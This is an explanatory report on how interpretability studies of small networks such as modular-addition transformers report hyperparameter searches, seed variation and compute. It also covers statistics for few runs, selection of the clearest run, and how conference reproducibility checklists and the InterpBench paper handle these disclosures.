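# Reporting hyperparameter search, variation between random seeds, and compute in interpretability studies of small networks

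## What hyperparameters, random seeds and compute mean for a study of a small network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights or parameters, start at random values and change during training until the outputs fit the data. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers try to recover it from the weights and from the activations, which are the intermediate numbers computed while the network processes an input. They call this work reverse-engineering, and they call the algorithm they arrive at the network's mechanism.

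Much of this research uses small networks, meaning ones that researchers can retrain many times within one study. These have from a few thousand to a few hundred million parameters. A typical paper trains such a network on a simple task, analyzes one trained copy, and concludes from that copy how networks of this kind solve the task. To reproduce the conclusion, another group needs to know which training settings the researchers tried, how much the result varied when they trained again from a different random start, and how much computation the study took.

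### Modular addition

The most popular example in the field is addition modulo a prime number p, which works like arithmetic on a clock with p hours. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 113, the answer to 100 + 20 is 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so researchers can check the network on all of them.

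Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (a very small version of the architecture behind language models) on 30% of these questions and then worked out what it computes. The first layer of weights places each number on a circle: a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The middle of the network multiplies these values together in the combinations that school trigonometry prescribes for adding two angles:

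$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last layer gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest exactly when c is the right answer.

A single frequency would not separate the right answer from wrong ones well enough. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two waves is much lower than the correct answer's. The main model that Nanda and colleagues analysed adds up five such waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To test this account, they removed frequencies from the network's outputs. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others reduced the error by 70%.

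This is strong evidence about one network. A different start might have led to another algorithm, and studying the main model alone could not reveal that. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes the problem in terms of samples and populations. A "model instance" is one architecture with one set of initial parameters and one training dataset. A researcher who only wants to describe that instance can stop once the mechanism is clear, but one who wants to generalize to other networks has a sample of one, and often hasn't said which population it comes from. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training, remarks that researchers typically do not know whether the circuits (subsets of a network's components that carry out some behaviour) in the much-studied language model GPT-2 Small would exist under another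 random seed.

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same settings as their main model and found the trigonometric algorithm in all of them. The frequencies differed. The main model used five, but none of the other four networks did; one used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. All five networks had memorised their training questions by about step 1,400, but they mastered the remaining questions at different times, after the long delay that researchers call grokking. The four extra runs therefore showed that, in a sentence such as "the network adds numbers by rotating round a circle at five frequencies", the rotation was common to every network, while the use of five frequencies was particular to the main model.

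### Settings, seeds and runs

A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers fix before training begins. For the main model above, the hyperparameters included a network width of 128, the use of 30% of the questions for training, a learning rate of 0.001, which controls the size of each correction to the weights, and a weight decay of 1, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero. In a sweep, researchers train the network with many different values of these settings. Some researchers try every combination on a grid, some draw values at random from a stated range, and many adjust by hand after looking at the last result. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (*Show Your Work*, 2019) call manual search the least reproducible of these methods because different people make different decisions.

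The random seed is the number from which the computer generates all its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order in which the data arrive. The same seed, on the same code and machine, should give the same network. A run is one training of a network with one set of hyperparameters and one seed. Comparing two runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. Testing how a result depends on a hyperparameter requires several seeds at each value, because otherwise a difference between runs could also be due to chance.

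A researcher interpreting a trained network has to choose which inputs to run, which components to disable and how (ablation), and where to set the threshold above which a component counts as important. These analysis settings can change the result even when the network stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of changing the inputs. They took three fixed language models, drew a new sample of input prompts 100 times, and ran the same circuit search on each sample. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either, which gives 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. The average was 0.56, and none of the disagreement came from the training seed because the models were not retrained.

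The word "seed" can be ambiguous, because analysis programs have seeds too. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of one model on one task, the seed selects which prompts enter the sample. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split another network's activations into readable features, often keep fewer than half of their features when only the autoencoder's seed changes. "Results over five seeds" may therefore refer to five trained networks or to five analyses of one network, and only the first can support a claim about what training produces.

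For a claim about what training does, the unit of replication is the run, because each run is an independent repetition. In the main model of Nanda and colleagues, 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer closely follow a wave of a single frequency. That is good evidence that the description fits this network, but the 433 neurons were trained together from one set of initial weights, so they count as one observation of what training does. The 12,769 questions don't add further observations either, for the same reason. A researcher who trains ten networks and analyses each with five samples of inputs has fifty measurements but only ten independent runs.

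### Spread and error

Suppose, to take an invented case, that five runs with identical settings learn to answer unseen questions after 9, 10, 11, 12 and 18 thousand steps. The mean is 12 thousand. The standard deviation s describes how far single runs typically lie from that mean, and the standard error describes how uncertain the mean itself is:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

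Here x̄ is the mean and n is the number of independent runs. The five distances from the mean are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6. Their squares add up to 50. Dividing by 4 gives 12.5, and the square root of that is s = 3.5 thousand steps. Dividing s by √5 gives a standard error of 1.6 thousand steps. More runs will not make s shrink, since it describes how much training varies from run to run. They do reduce the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many runs.

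A 95% confidence interval for the mean is x̄ ± t × SE. The multiplier t is larger for small samples because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s. For five runs (four degrees of freedom), t is 2.78, compared with 1.96 for a very large sample (NIST, 2015). The interval is therefore 12 ± 4.4 thousand steps, or about 7.6 to 16.4 thousand.

A paper could correctly report this result as 12 ± 3.5 (standard deviation), 12 ± 1.6 (standard error) or 12 ± 4.4 (95% confidence interval). These suggest very different degrees of certainty, so an error bar without a label is nearly useless. The confidence interval is for the mean, though it is easily mistaken for a forecast of the next run. The usual interval for one further run multiplies t by s√(1 + 1/n) and extends from about 1 to 23 thousand steps, so a single repeat that took 20 thousand steps would not contradict the result.

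The formula assumes that the runs come from a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution, a condition given in Open Oregon's textbook chapter *8.4 Small Sample Confidence Intervals and the Student’s t-Distribution*. Training times often have a long tail of slow runs, and the 18 in the example may come from such a tail. Without that run, the mean is 10.5 and the interval is 8.4 to 12.6, a narrower range that would mislead readers. With so few runs, it is probably best to report all five numbers so that readers can see the slow run.

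### Mechanisms that no run showed

Averages suit quantities such as training time. Claims about mechanisms more often take the form "every network we looked at did it this way", and for these the useful question is how common an alternative could be without having turned up. If a share π of all runs would produce some other mechanism, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for π gives the largest share that the runs leave plausible at the 95% level:

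$$\pi_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Medical statisticians use the same bound for side effects that no patient in a small trial has had, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it from the binomial distribution. The bound is 45% for five runs, 26% for ten and 3% for a hundred. For a single run it is 95%, so training one network rules out almost nothing.

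Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm for modular addition in all five of their networks, but by this bound the result is still compatible with 45% of runs learning something else. That doesn't make such a high rate likely, since the bound uses only the count and a researcher may have theoretical reasons to expect one algorithm. In that case the conclusion rests on the theory, and the researcher should say so in the paper. Few studies have enough runs for the count itself to be informative. One that does, on finding the largest number in a list, has 151 seeds and a bound of 2%.

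For repeated runs to support a general claim, they must be independent draws from the population the claim covers, so a hundred seeds at one learning rate put no limit on what happens at another. The test researchers apply to each run must also be able to detect an alternative mechanism. If it checks only for features that two mechanisms share, a hundred successes are little evidence of which one the networks contain.

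### Choosing the clearest run

Reverse-engineering a network by hand takes weeks, so people understandably prefer to work on one whose structure stands out clearly. This is a problem when a paper shows that network without mentioning the others. Suppose that only 20% of runs turn out clean, in the sense that one simple mechanism explains nearly everything. The chance that ten runs include at least one clean one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so researchers who train ten networks will usually have a clean example to publish, even though four out of five networks trained this way are muddled.

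A clean result from the best of ten runs is weak evidence of how often training produces clean results. Ten runs are almost certain to include a clean one if 60% of runs are clean, and nearly as likely to if only 20% are. If the authors had instead chosen seed 0 in advance and analysed whatever it produced, a clean result would be three times as probable at the 60% rate as at the 20% rate. The strength of the evidence depends on how the network was selected, even if both procedures yield a network with identical weights. Authors can fix this by stating in one sentence how many runs they trained and how they chose the main model.

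Machine learning met the same difficulty earlier in the form of benchmark scores, where the authors of a new method would report the best result they had found and leave out how long they had looked. The proposal in *Show Your Work* was to report results as a function of search effort. If V is the score of one randomly chosen configuration, the best of n independent draws is at most v only when every draw is, so the probability of that is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score after n trials is then

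$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_{v} v\,\big(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\big)$$

where P̂ is simply the fraction of the observed runs that satisfy the condition. The formula needs no new experiments. It re-uses the runs that the search has already produced, provided that they came from random sampling and not from someone's running adjustments.

The five invented runs show this effect if we use the fastest run instead of the highest score, since the formula works the same way for a minimum. On average, a single run takes 12 thousand steps, the faster of two takes 10.4 thousand, and the fastest of five takes 9.4 thousand. If a paper reports its fastest run, trying more seeds will by itself make the training recipe look better.

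Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression beat a neural network at classifying the sentiment of sentences when each got fewer than ten hyperparameter trials, but lost with larger budgets. They also estimated that a random search would need 55 trials and 18 days of processor time to match the published score of a well-known question-answering model. The original paper had not mentioned this effort. In a random sample of fifty papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched. Conference checklists now include these items.

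The estimator's flaw is that it can draw the same run twice, which is why the fastest of five comes out above at 9.4 instead of 9, the actual fastest. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator is biased and derived an unbiased version. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, which they attributed to lower variance. The choice of estimator hardly matters for interpretability, but the practice of publishing the number of attempts next to the best one carries over.

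### Counting the computation

Computational effort is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. In this report, FLOPs means a total number of operations, while hardware makers use the similar abbreviation FLOPS for operations per second. The measure is appealing because it does not depend on the machine.

For transformers there is a rule of thumb, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out:

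$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

A token is one unit of input, such as a word fragment or, in modular addition, one of the symbols a, b and "=". To compute its output, the network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

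The modular addition network has about 197,000 parameters in its main layers. Its training set holds about 3,830 questions of three tokens each, and training passes through the full set 40,000 times, for a total of about 460 million tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. A processor that sustained ten trillion operations a second would finish in about a minute.

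In a small network, the choice of which parameters to count can greatly change the compute estimate. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding tables, which convert tokens into vectors, because this gave them cleaner trends in the large models they cared about. The tables that convert numbers into vectors and vectors back into scores add only about 29,000 parameters when there are 113 numbers to represent. But a one-layer network of the same width with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens needs 6.4 million parameters to turn its final vector into a score for each token, about 33 times as many as in the layers themselves. These parameters take part in the arithmetic at every step, so leaving them out would understate the compute more than thirtyfold. The fuller formula in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, includes a term for them. Authors who use the short rule should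 say which parameters they counted.

One run is in any case only a small part of a study. The total is

$$C_{\text{total}} = \text{configurations} \times \text{seeds} \times \text{cost per run} + \text{analysis}$$

A sweep over 5 learning rates and 4 values of weight decay, with 10 seeds each, takes 200 runs, so a paper that reports compute for its main model alone understates the training compute by a factor of 200. The conventional statement "We used ten seeds" is also ambiguous. It could mean ten runs at each of the 20 settings, or one run at each setting and then ten more at the best one. The second design takes only 30 runs and supports much weaker claims about the other 19 settings. Sweeps take a lot of compute in larger work too. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that its hyperparameter sweep used about as much compute as the experiment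 it was meant to support.

The compute total should also include discarded runs, and reporting them takes little space. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026), for example, reports three seeds per experiment, about 587 hours on a single graphics processor, and an estimated 25 more hours for failed and preliminary runs.

The analysis term can be large. Measuring exactly how much each connection in a network matters takes about two passes through the network for every connection on every input, so 10,000 connections and 1,000 inputs mean 20 million passes. Méloux and colleagues could do the exact calculation only for the smallest of their three models. The formula leaves out human labour. All 200 runs of the imaginary sweep would take a few hours of machine time if each took as much compute as the modular addition network, but the number of analysed networks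 usually stays low because reading weights by hand takes weeks.

For tiny networks, the operation count is also a poor guide to running time. In *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) timed matrix multiplications of many sizes on a graphics processor. For matrices with about 4,096 rows and columns or more, running time rose in proportion to the number of operations. For small matrices, running time and operation count were nearly unrelated, and some calculations with fewer operations took longer, because the processor spent its time fetching numbers from memory and starting each calculation rather than doing arithmetic.

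Starting a calculation on a graphics processor takes a roughly fixed amount of time, regardless of the size of the matrices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) approximates the time a computer needs to issue instructions to the graphics processor as the number of launches times the time per launch, plus software overhead. Halving the width of the modular addition network would cut the arithmetic in its layers to a quarter, but each step would still have the same number of operations, so training might finish hardly any sooner. *The Framework Tax* (2023) describes the extreme case in trained networks that are only answering queries. When launch time dominates, the response time stays constant regardless of how much there is to compute.

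Hours alone can't replace an operation count, because they depend on the machine and the software, and Bartoldson and colleagues consider comparisons of training time across papers "dubious at best". It is better for a study of a small network to report both. The operation count allows comparison with other work, and the hours, with the hardware named, help readers judge whether they have the resources to repeat the study.

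## What conferences ask authors to disclose

Most rules about reporting settings, seeds and compute come from machine learning conferences. The best known are in the checklist of NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the field's leading meetings. Authors attach the checklist to their paper, and NeurIPS rejects submissions without it before review.

The 2026 version of the NeurIPS paper checklist has 16 questions. Authors answer each with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final version with the paper. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it. NeurIPS gives the example of leaving out error bars because they would take too much computation. That justification is stronger for large language models than for small networks, which take little computation to retrain even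 if they are slow to analyse by hand.

### Settings, error bars and compute in the NeurIPS checklist

Question 6 is about experimental settings. Authors must confirm that the paper gives all the training and test details readers need to understand the results, including the hyperparameters and "how they were chosen". The main text should contain enough detail to make sense of the results, and the full list can go in an appendix or the code. Authors could explain how they chose the hyperparameters with "we tuned them by hand", without giving the values they tried or the number of attempts.

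Question 7, on statistical significance, has the most detailed guidance. Authors can answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They should name the source of variation that each bar captures, such as the split between training and test data, the initial weights, or a complete rerun under the same conditions. For interpretability this may be the most useful line in the checklist, because it lets readers tell whether a bar covers five trained networks or five analyses of one network. Authors should also explain how they calculated the bar, state their assumptions, and say whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

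NeurIPS advises authors who have not checked that their errors are normally distributed to report "two sigmas" and leave out the percentage, because a bar of two sigmas on each side matches a confidence interval of about 96% only if the errors are normal. With few runs, the percentage is wrong even for normal errors. For example, with five runs, the mean plus or minus two standard errors contains the true mean only about 88% of the time. NeurIPS also warns against symmetric bars that reach impossible values, such as a negative error rate or an accuracy above 100%.

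Question 8 covers compute. Authors should describe the type of processor, the memory and the running time, and give the compute for each run and an estimate of the total. They should also disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the experiments in the paper, for instance because of preliminary or failed runs. NeurIPS does not ask how much more, so a paper can meet the request by mentioning "some additional preliminary experiments" without saying how many there were.

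### The separate compute reports

In 2026 NeurIPS also began asking authors for a separate report on their use of compute. According to its handbook, NeurIPS makes part of this report optional and does not use it in reviewing. The model was a form that CVPR, the main computer vision conference, introduced for its own 2026 meeting. CVPR divides the form into five sections:

| Section | What authors report | Status |
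|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware | Mandatory |
| 2 | Compute for the main result: training and evaluating the final model and the strongest baseline | Optional |
| 3 | Total development compute, including failed attempts | Optional |
| 4 | Anonymised training logs | Optional |
| 5 | Verification, with a box for comments | Mandatory |

The mandatory sections take about five minutes, and Section 2 takes another 10 to 15. Authors who cannot share their data, or prefer not to, may still submit the form and explain why in the comment box. CVPR later clarified that acceptable reasons include lack of time, proprietary constraints and competition.

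In the imaginary sweep of 200 runs described earlier, Section 2 would cover only the run that produced the main model, plus any baseline, while Section 3 would cover all 200 runs and the failed attempts before them. Since Section 3 is optional, authors can leave out nearly all of their training compute without breaking a rule.

CVPR keeps compute reporting forms from reviewers and area chairs, publishes only aggregated results, and deletes the link between each form and its paper six months after the conference. The forms can therefore show how computing power is distributed across the field, but they don't help anyone reproduce a particular study.

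CVPR announced that it might compare authors' hardware with their review scores and acceptance decisions. An attendee's newsletter, *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), reports that acceptance among the 16,092 submissions "correlated strongly with a higher GPU count", but gives no figures for the correlation. It suggests that researchers with more GPUs run more experiments and so are more likely to find something that works. But laboratories with more GPUs may also have more experienced staff, and the correlation cannot separate the two effects. NeurIPS does not seem to have published results from its own report yet.

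### Whether checklists changed what papers disclose

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 reproducibility programme that introduced the NeurIPS checklist. The programme also included a code-sharing policy and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. It was partly a response to studies in which new methods no longer looked better than old ones once researchers searched both methods' hyperparameters more thoroughly, or just changed the random initial weights.

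The 2019 checklist was stricter than the current one on two points. Authors had to say whether they gave the range of hyperparameters they had considered and the exact number of evaluation runs. The 2026 questions don't explicitly mention either.

In the first set of answers, authors said for 87% of submissions that they had clearly defined their measures and statistics, but for 36% they judged that error bars did not apply to their results. Reviewers confirmed that code was supplied for 71.5% of the submissions whose authors claimed to have supplied it. Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the answers useful for evaluating a paper. Pineau and colleagues said they did not yet have conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

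Better evidence comes from natural language processing, where conferences adopted a similar checklist in 2020. It included questions on the bounds of each hyperparameter, the number of search trials and the method of choosing values. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 sets of answers from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. For ten of the items, they could compare the answers with fifty papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues had examined by hand, and reporting had increased for eight.

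This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Researchers read the 2018 papers themselves, but the later figures come from authors describing their own work, and the NeurIPS experience with code shows that authors claim more than reviewers can confirm. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports are likely to be too high, but note that the baseline may be too high as well, since it included only papers with experiments. Practice might also have improved without a checklist. Any initial gain did not continue, as the rate of any given answer differed between the four conferences by 2.2 percentage points or less on average.

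Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except that papers with "yes" to every question did worse than the trend. They suspect that some of these authors ticked everything to get through the submission form. They recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable.

The language-processing conference EMNLP did this in 2025 for a newer checklist that also covers ethics. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 accepted papers. In the main track, 44.9% of "no" answers had either no justification or one of ten words or fewer. In 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%), the authors contradicted themselves, for example by saying they had used no datasets or software and then saying they had documented them.

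Word counts are a crude test of quality, since a justification as short as "We trained each network once" is complete and useful. Authors did better on the questions about experiments, which cover compute, hyperparameter search and whether a result is a single run, a mean or a maximum. They answered "yes" to these more often than to the questions about ethics, and justified their "no" answers best. Still, the contradictions are hard to explain except by carelessness. Publication did not prevent them, and without a comparable set of unpublished answers, nobody can tell whether it reduced them.

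### How the InterpBench authors answered

None of these studies looked at interpretability papers separately, so this section applies the questions to one, *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). It presents 86 small transformers for testing methods that search for circuits. Such tests are difficult with ordinary networks because nobody knows the true circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore chose each circuit in advance and trained the network to use it. During training, they swapped the activations of individual components between inputs and applied two penalties. The first penalised the network if a component inside the circuit did not behave as planned, and the second if a component outside the circuit affected the output. A hyperparameter called the strictness weight sets the size of the second penalty.

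The authors used an older version of the NeurIPS checklist, with similar questions, and answered "yes" to those on settings, error bars and compute.

The authors refer readers to the section describing the benchmark for training details, including how they chose the hyperparameters. That section gives the learning rate, the batch size, the stopping rule and a range of 0.4 to 10 for the strictness weight, "depending on the task". An appendix lists the weight for each of the 16 main networks: nine used 0.4, five used 1, one used 0.5 and one used 10. The paper also reports a sweep on four tasks, in which 0.5 worked best on average. Readers can therefore copy the settings, but the section does not explain why one task needed a weight 25 times as large as most of the others.

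For error bars, the authors point to an experiment in which they trained networks on seven tasks with ten seeds each. The standard deviation of test scores across seeds was at most about 1 percentage point for some tasks and 4 to 5 points for others. This is useful for judging the training method, but the paper's main comparison is between methods of finding circuits. Gupta and colleagues compared these methods on 16 networks, one for each task, and concluded that ACDC beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). The seed experiment does not show whether the ranking would change if they retrained those networks. This omission is less serious than it would be in a paper about what training naturally produces, because the authors set out to build these networks and checked the circuit in each one.

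The question on compute was whether the authors had included the total amount. They answered "yes" and cited a passage that gives the processor (a single NVIDIA RTX A6000) and a usual training time of 1 to 8 hours per network, but no total. At that rate, the 86 published networks would have taken roughly 90 to 690 hours to train. This estimate excludes the circuit searches and the sweeps, which had 70 runs for each value of the strictness weight in the seed experiment. A reader planning to repeat the study would not know whether to expect days or months of processor time.

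InterpBench is more open than many papers, with public code, public networks and a proper seed experiment. Its answers show that a careful team can write "yes" in good faith and still leave out some of the requested information.

### Arguments for and against the rules

The best argument for disclosure rules is that authors often have the missing information but haven't written it down. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt by Edward Raff to reproduce 255 machine learning papers. Raff succeeded with 63.5% overall, 85% when the original authors helped, and only 4% when they did not reply. The size of this gap suggests that many papers lacked details their authors could have supplied, though part of it may arise because authors who trust their results are more willing to answer. A checklist makes authors look for missing details at submission, before they have forgotten which runs they discarded.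 In medicine, the CONSORT checklist has already made reports of clinical trials more complete.

An honest "no" to a disclosure question is also useful. If authors state that they trained one network because they could only analyse one by hand, readers know how far to trust a general claim. This works only if reviewers don't penalise the admission, and NeurIPS tells them that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

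Critics object that checklists turn into box-ticking, and the EMNLP results partly support this. Jinnath and Zhao propose that the submission form should disable follow-up questions once an author has answered "no" to the main one, and that it should reject empty justifications. These changes would be easy to make and would remove the contradictions. They would not have caught the missing total in InterpBench, where the justification refers to a real passage about compute. Only a reviewer who compares the passage with the question can notice the omission, and reviewers have little time.

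Some authors also find the rules burdensome. CVPR issued its clarification three weeks before the deadline for supplementary materials, partly because authors might not have time to gather detailed records. This is hardest for authors who must reconstruct old experiments from bills and memory. With small networks, a few lines of code can save the settings, seed and duration of each run as it happens, so fully documenting a 200-run sweep should take very little effort if researchers start early enough.

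A more serious problem for interpretability is that the designers of these questions were mostly thinking of papers that compare models' performance. Some authors told the organisers of the language-processing conferences that the questions did not fit their work, for instance because they trained no models or took their hyperparameters from earlier papers. Authors answered "N/A" to every hyperparameter question in 22% of submissions. CVPR's efficiency awards likewise depend on measures such as compute per improvement in performance, which is meaningless for a study that explains a network without improving it.

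Other questions in the NeurIPS checklist are broader. Under Question 1, a paper's claims should reflect how far the results are likely to generalise, and under Question 2, authors should discuss limitations such as having tested an approach "with a few runs". Authors who analyse one network and then make claims about how "networks" solve a task arguably violate both. However, authors and reviewers have to make this connection themselves, and they may not count analysed networks as runs when the paper also reports accuracy over many seeds.

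### What the questions miss about a mechanism

Suppose researchers train ten networks on modular addition and all ten reach 100% accuracy. They inspect the weights, set aside six networks that seem muddled, and publish a detailed analysis of the cleanest of the other four. They list every hyperparameter and explain how they chose each one. They report accuracy over ten seeds, with a zero-width error bar because every run scored the same. Their compute total includes all ten runs. They can truthfully answer "yes" to Questions 6, 7 and 8, but readers will not know that the published algorithm describes one network and that six others looked different.

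The error bar measures the spread in accuracy, so it doesn't support the paper's claim about the mechanism. Networks with identical scores can compute their answers in different ways. A mechanism is also a category, so it has no standard deviation. The equivalent disclosure is how many networks the researchers trained, how many they examined, what test they applied to each, and how many passed. Question 7 allows authors to provide "other appropriate information" in place of error bars, which could include these details, but nothing in the guidance would prompt authors to report them.

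NeurIPS also does not ask how authors chose the network they analysed. It does ask how they chose the hyperparameters, and the two choices can be closely related. A researcher who tries several values of weight decay and keeps the one that gives the most readable weights has selected a mechanism, even if they then analyse the first seed. To judge the result, readers need to know the range of values tried and why the researcher preferred one. Authors answering the 2019 checklist would have given the range, and they might have given the reason in response to its question about the method of selection.

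The checklist covers almost no analysis settings. Question 6 refers to "training and test details", and most authors would not take this to include how they disabled a component or the threshold at which they counted it as important. InterpBench shows how much these choices can matter. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's activations with their average, components outside the intended circuits had almost no effect on the output, but some had large effects when the activations were set to zero. In the worst of the 16 tasks, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output for 75% of inputs, compared with 0% when they used the average. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, but they also acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely correct. They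 published both sets of results, though the checklist did not require it.

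## Grokking: how the settings searched decide what there is to explain

Grokking is delayed generalisation. A network fits its training data early, keeps answering unseen questions badly for a long time, and then learns to answer them almost perfectly. The delay is puzzling because a network that already gets every training question right seems to have little left to learn. Researchers have proposed many explanations, some of which hold only for the hyperparameter settings the researchers searched.

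### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on twelve operations, including addition and division modulo 97. For each operation, they showed the network part of the table of answers and tested it on the rest. In their best-known run, the network learned division from half of the table. It answered nearly all its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to do as well on unseen questions.

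The length of the delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured the median time to generalise over seven seeds for the operation of combining two rearrangements of five objects. When they trained on 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point less data lengthened the median by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% made it five to eight times as long. With much more data, accuracy on training and unseen questions rose together, leaving no delay to explain. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

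They also varied the optimiser, the batch size, the learning rate and several kinds of noise and regularisation. Weight decay helped most. With it, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise as it did with most of the other changes. The learning rate had to be within a range of about one order of magnitude, so a search that changed it a hundredfold at each step could have missed generalisation.

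Power and colleagues gave their final settings in full and used three seeds for most experiments. They said they had tuned the settings on two of the operations, balancing performance against simplicity, but they did not list the values they tried. For their best-known run, they raised the training budget from the usual 100,000 steps to a million and switched off weight decay, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

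### What held across the settings of Nanda and colleagues

Nanda and colleagues trained their main model, the modular addition network described earlier, with the same learning rate and weight decay as most of the networks in the original study. Part of the hyperparameter search behind this model therefore probably took place in that study, which does not report the ranges searched.

Besides running five seeds at these settings, Nanda and colleagues varied the share of data, the number of layers, the prime and the form of regularisation. Grokking occurred in a fairly small region of the settings they tried. At p = 113, networks trained on 10% or 20% of the questions had not generalised after 40,000 steps, those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalised at once. At p = 401, 30% of the questions is a much larger number than at p = 113, and the networks generalised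 immediately at all six weight decays tried, from 0.3 to 8. At p = 53, networks with the original weight decay of 1 never generalised. They then tried other values "to observe grokking" and found it at a weight decay of 5.

That last search was reasonable for researchers who wanted to study grokking, but they chose the settings partly because grokking happened there. The statement that small transformers "consistently exhibit grokking" is true of those settings, but readers can't infer from it how common grokking is among reasonable settings.

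The finding about the mechanism held more widely. The paper lists 21 further networks that generalised with weight decay, with one or two layers and three different primes, and Nanda and colleagues concluded that all of them use some variation of the trigonometric algorithm. The number of frequencies ranged from two to five. A sum of waves at the key frequencies explained at least 84% of the variation in the output scores of 20 networks, but only 64% in the one trained on 80% of the questions. The list omits the networks for p = 401, which also generalised.

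The networks trained with dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training, were less similar. They used between five and nine frequencies, and their embedding tables did not show the clean pattern of a few waves. A researcher who had used only weight decay would have thought that pattern was a general feature of networks that learn modular addition.

Nanda and colleagues published their code and trained networks, so others can check the analysis directly. They did not give a running time, a compute total, or the number of settings they tried before the ones they reported. They write that more weight decay makes grokking faster, but then give average times that show the opposite, with about 3,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1, and 20,000 at 3. The caption of the accompanying plots agrees with the written claim, so they probably swapped the first and last numbers.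 A table with one line per run would have shown whether they did.

### Mapping the outcomes

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, searched settings systematically and drew the results as maps. Physicists draw phase diagrams to show at which temperatures and pressures a substance is solid, liquid or gas. These maps show at which learning rates and weight decays a network ends up in one of four phases:

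| Phase | Over 90% on training data within 100,000 steps | Over 90% on unseen data within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Most of the maps describe a toy model made up of an embedding table and a decoder, a small ordinary network that turns the sum of two embeddings into an answer. Liu and colleagues kept the learning rate of the embeddings at 0.001 and varied the decoder's from 0.00001 to 0.01. They varied the decoder's weight decay from 0 to 10 when the network output a vector of numbers and from 0 to 20 when it chose among answers.

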